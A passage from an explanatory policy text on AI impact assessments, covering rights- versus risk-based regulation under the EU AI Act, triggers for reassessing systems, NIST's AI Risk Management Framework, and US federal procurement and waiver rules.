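Au Yeung's fourth recommendation, a ban on systems with unacceptable risks, still starts from risk, and some campaigners object to that whole approach. The digital rights organisation Access Now made this case a few months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The argument in Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* runs roughly as follows:

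1. A risk-based law has companies weigh their own operational risks against people's fundamental rights.
2. People keep their rights whatever the level of risk, so nobody may trade those rights against a company's interests.
3. Companies want to sell their products, which gives them a reason to understate the risks.
4. Some uses, such as remote biometric identification, are incompatible with human rights, and no safeguard can change that.

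Access Now concludes that the law should start from rights. Every use of AI would need a human rights impact assessment, developers would have to show that their systems don't violate rights, and governments would ban uses incompatible with human rights. Risk assessment could still help decide what should follow from the rights assessment.

The claim that rights can't be traded holds for commercial interests but is too strong as a general rule. European law allows governments to limit many rights when the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, a test that involves weighing the right against the aim. Lindsay and Thomas take a middle position. They put human rights first, with rare exceptions, and so want some human rights analysis for every AI system, but they would let low-risk systems stop after the early steps. The point about companies' incentives is harder to answer,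 and it also applies to public agencies that assess themselves.

If no safeguard can make certain uses of AI acceptable, a ban seems the obvious response. The AI Act's rule on live facial recognition is a good test of that response. The 2021 proposal banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. A civil society statement published by Amnesty International (2021) called for removing the exceptions on the grounds that they undermined the necessity and proportionality required by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final Act kept exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. To use these exceptions, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and must first complete a fundamental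 rights impact assessment.

So the ban includes an assessment, which involves the weighing that Access Now rejected. But legislators now choose the permitted purposes and a judge or independent authority reviews each case, so no company decides whether its own product is acceptable. This largely addresses the worry about self-interest. Only a ban without exceptions could satisfy people who think the practice violates rights in every case.

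A ban also covers only the practices that legislators list. In the same statement, civil society groups asked for a ban on software that supposedly infers people's emotions, but the final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Access Now softened its position once there was a text to amend, and in its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal a workable framework that needed significant changes.

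### When to assess again

The white paper recommends periodic reassessment because some systems keep learning. Another reason, given by Watkins and colleagues, is that an assessment before launch has to rely on earlier cases and laboratory tests, so some effects become visible only later.

Under the Government of Canada's guide to its directive, a department must update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment after a significant modification, meaning a change in scope or functionality that could affect decisions. Examples include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients, and use for another service. Departments don't need to update the assessment for routine maintenance, security patches, a move to new servers, or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities much the same.

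Canada's rule depends on how a change affects decisions, while the rule in the EU's AI Act depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. The EU's approach rewards planning, but it may also tempt providers to describe future changes as broadly as a regulator will accept.

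One weakness of triggers based on changes is that they can miss gradual drift. The reviewers of Canada's visa triage model endorsed retraining it every three months. Suppose each retraining changed the result for 2% of applicants. A department might reasonably consider each change minor and not trigger a new assessment. But after two years and eight retrainings, up to 16% of applicants could get a different result from the one the assessed version would have given.

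The second weakness is that results can change even when the software doesn't. Smart Check's bias reversed when the city moved from past cases to live applications. People's behaviour also changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

Reviews on a fixed schedule catch both problems, but possibly late. Lindsay and Thomas therefore recommend a review every year and another within 90 days of a material change. They report that Colorado's AI law set a similar rule for high-risk systems. But an agency that handles 1,000 claims a month could process about 3,000 with the changed software before the review was due, so risky changes need a review before they go live.

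General-purpose models make it harder to decide what counts as a change. Benefits software may run on a language model that the supplier updates several times a year. Under a strict reading of Canada's rule, each update that improved the model's analysis would require a new assessment, while under a loose reading most updates would count as maintenance. The department may not know enough to choose between these readings, since the companies in Berrick's study had trouble getting information from suppliers.

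Agents carry out a series of steps on their own, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that existing models of human oversight assume a classifier, meaning software that sorts a case and passes the result to a person. A benefits agent might request bank records, write to the claimant and close the file. If the office lets the agent close files, the possible harm grows even though the underlying model is the same. New tools and permissions should therefore count as changes.

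The office could keep a fixed set of past claims and run it through the system after every update. It would compare the results with those of the version it last assessed, because comparing each version only with the previous one would miss gradual drift. It would fully reassess the system if more than a set share of results changed, or if the software gained new tasks, tools or groups of claimants. Amsterdam's experience suggests that tests on past cases aren't enough, so the office would still need to monitor live decisions and review the whole system on a fixed date.

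## Getting organisations to use a voluntary framework

Au Yeung's sixth recommendation is to tie assessments to purchasing, which concerns whether organisations will assess their systems at all. Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework, and NIST cannot make anyone use it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the finished framework, acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give organisations the right incentives. It also notes that a system may harm people who do not use it.

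### How purchasing changes the incentive

In the benefits software example, using invented figures, a thorough assessment would cost the seller $50,000. It would prevent $400,000 of harm to claimants, but only $10,000 of losses to the seller, mostly from complaints and repairs. The total benefit would far exceed the cost, but the seller would lose $40,000 by doing the assessment.

A buyer can change this. Before inviting bids, the agency announces that it will favour sellers who provide an assessment. It checks what they send, writes the promised safeguards into the contract and keeps the right to end the contract if the seller breaks those promises. A seller now gains from an assessment if:

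own losses avoided + (increase in chance of winning × profit on the contract) > cost of the assessment

If the contract would bring a profit of $300,000 and an assessment raises the chance of winning it by 20 percentage points, the left side is $10,000 + $60,000 = $70,000. The assessment now pays for itself, although the seller still bears almost none of the harm to claimants.

The incentive weakens when the seller doesn't need the buyer. If the profit is $100,000, the left side falls to $30,000 and the assessment no longer pays, so the seller would rather skip it and accept a smaller chance of winning. If the agency made the assessment compulsory, a seller with plenty of other customers might not bid, and the agency might have to drop either the requirement or the product. Companies that never sell to governments don't face this pressure.

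Box-ticking is a harder problem. Suppose the seller could produce a superficial assessment for $5,000 that prevents no harm. If the agency can't tell the difference, the superficial version brings a net gain of $55,000 and the thorough one only $20,000. The agency would have to catch about 58% of superficial assessments for the thorough one to pay equally well. That assumes a seller who is caught loses only its advantage on this contract, so a ban from future bidding would lower the figure. The officials who check may also be the ones who want the software, which gives them a reason to check less carefully.

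### What NIST produced

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and training. *Map* establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *Manage* covers decisions about what to do about the risks.

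An agency with the benefits software would start with Govern by deciding who answers for the system. Under Map, it would record the software's purpose and estimate how often it would wrongly refuse benefits and how much harm that would do. Under Measure, it would test the software for errors and bias in conditions similar to those in the benefits office. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead and how to respond to each serious risk. The agency would repeat the work as the system or its setting changed.

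The AI RMF covers impact assessment mostly in its Map function, whose fifth category deals with effects on individuals, communities and society. The results help organisations decide early on whether to build or use the system. Under the Govern function, teams should also document possible impacts and communicate them more widely. The framework has no standard form or score like Canada's, and NIST stresses that the listed actions are not a checklist. Organisations may choose only some of the categories, so a buyer can't tell which ones a seller has applied from its statement that it "uses the AI RMF".

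The framework also lets each organisation set its own *risk tolerance*, which is much the same as the risk appetite in the UK toolkit. One agency might accept wrongful refusals in 5% of cases and another in only 1%, and both could be following the framework. NIST argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting, which is a fair reason not to set the same limit for restaurant recommendations and medical devices. But it means that a buyer who requires sellers to follow the AI RMF also has to state the highest error rate it will accept and how it will measure that rate.

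### The framework and the six recommendations

The finished framework overlaps a good deal with Au Yeung's advice. This doesn't prove that Au Yeung influenced NIST, because NIST worked on the framework for 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* overview on its AI resource site.

| Au Yeung's recommendation | Closest match in the AI RMF | Main difference |
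|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the shared safeguards | Human oversight, documentation, bias evaluation, monitoring and independent review | Reviewers may be internal, and no outcome specifically calls for telling people that AI affects them |
| 2. Include inclusiveness and sustainability | Diversity and inclusion in risk management, and assessment of environmental impact | The diversity category is mainly about who manages the risks |
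| 3. Let affected people help design assessments | Feedback from outsiders and consultation with affected communities | Communities are consulted but do not set the criteria |
| 4. Ban systems with unacceptable risks | Stop development and use until the risks are manageable | The organisation decides what is unacceptable |
| 5. Reassess periodically | Regular review and continued monitoring | The organisation decides how often |
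| 6. Tie assessments to procurement | Policies on risks from other companies' software and data | Buyers need not ask for an assessment |

NIST's framework matches Au Yeung's guidance most closely on what an assessment should examine, and less closely where Au Yeung would give some power to people outside the organisation. An early NIST concept paper said that all stakeholders should be involved in managing risk, including, for some applications, affected communities. In the 2023 text, one outcome is that organisations consult those communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation that accepts a lot of risk could therefore decide to consult them very little.

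NIST goes further than the safeguards in the first recommendation in one respect, because its Measure function calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. A claimant who was wrongly refused would probably value this more than any other item in the table.

### The revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) reports this instruction and describes a revised framework as in progress.

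The instruction affects some parts of the framework much more than others. The third Govern category explicitly covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so NIST can hardly keep it in its present form. Another outcome calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The outcome on environmental impact and sustainability doesn't mention climate change, so NIST could keep it under a literal reading of the instruction. None of the 72 outcomes mentions misinformation. The instruction doesn't name fairness or bias either, so the outcome on testing for them could stay. Of Au Yeung's six recommendations, the second would therefore be affected most.

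NIST had not published the revised version of its framework by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still current. On the framework's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says it is revising version 1.0 but gives no completion date. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

### Extending the framework to general-purpose models

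NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through documents called profiles. It published one for generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

CLTC's researchers have written similar guidance for general-purpose models. Developers of benefits software can describe its intended use and the people it affects, but developers of a language model can't list everything customers will do with it, so an assessment based on intended use would miss much of the risk. The researchers keep NIST's four functions but recommend that developers look for foreseeable misuse, include catastrophic harm when they rate possible impacts, and set thresholds for unacceptable risk to help decide whether to go ahead. The thresholds fill part of the gap NIST left on risk tolerance, although developers still choose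 them and nobody has to follow the guidance.

### What federal agencies require

The US government has since made assessments compulsory for some of its own systems. On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda that replaced earlier ones from the Biden administration. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* covers how they buy it. Both exclude national security systems.

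Under the memo on use, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as rights, safety or access to services. The assessment must cover the expected benefits, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to document that they were following these and the other minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight. They must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

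The purchasing memo passes some of these demands on to sellers, in much the way Au Yeung proposed:

1. The agency makes an early judgement of whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses.
2. When practicable, it tells bidders so in the invitation to bid. It should also require enough information from them to complete the impact assessment.
3. It tests the proposed systems as far as practicable and checks the bids for new risks.
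4. It signs a contract that ensures compliance with the minimum practices and allows regular monitoring.

These rules apply to contracts from invitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts that agencies have extended since then. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a July 2026 entry in an international policy database, describes the memo as setting federal purchasing requirements. Both memos still appear to be in force.

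The monitoring rules are the best protection against box-ticking. An agency that evaluates a system independently must use data it has defined itself, and the seller should not be able to see that data. This makes it hard for the seller to prepare its software for the test, whereas it could write a reassuring document without improving the software. The agency may let the seller run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable.

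The US government has tied purchasing to assessments, but its purchasing memo doesn't mention NIST's AI RMF, the voluntary framework that Au Yeung wanted organisations to adopt. A seller that has followed the framework may find it easier to answer an agency's questions, but it gets no explicit credit under the memo.

### Exceptions and weak checks

Much depends on whether a use counts as high-impact. If the benefits software recommends refusals and an officer signs them, the agency could argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis for each decision. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also accepts that AI may contribute to an important decision without being its principal basis. This argument is harder to make under Canada's directive, which covers software that only recommends a decision.

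Federal hiring shows how agencies can use this leeway. OMB's list of significant effects includes access to employment. Yet the government's personnel agency suggested in an August 2026 memo that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If other agencies read the definition the same way, sellers of such tools will rarely have to supply information for an impact assessment.

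Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. Amsterdam's welfare pilot is a reason to be careful with this exemption, because the bias against women and Dutch nationals appeared only when the software was used on real applications.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements. The officer must explain in writing why a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver unless law or policy prevents it, so outsiders can at least count them. But under the memo, the same officer must also champion the agency's AI goals, which makes the officer a poor judge of whether a safeguard impedes operations too much.

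The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI policy lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even for prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Experts quickly warned about this. A seller that expects a waiver has little reason to pay for a thorough assessment.

### Rewards in state law

Besides using procurement, states can encourage companies to use the framework by offering them a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, included a similar defence based on the AI RMF, but legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect.

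A legal defence gives companies that don't sell to governments a reason to follow a framework, which procurement cannot do. The defence is worth more to a company that thinks it is likely to be sued. A company that expects regulators to leave it alone gains almost nothing from the Texas defence, whereas a seller that wants a contract has to satisfy the buyer before it earns any money. Courts would also have to decide what substantial compliance means when NIST lets organisations choose which parts of its guidance to follow.
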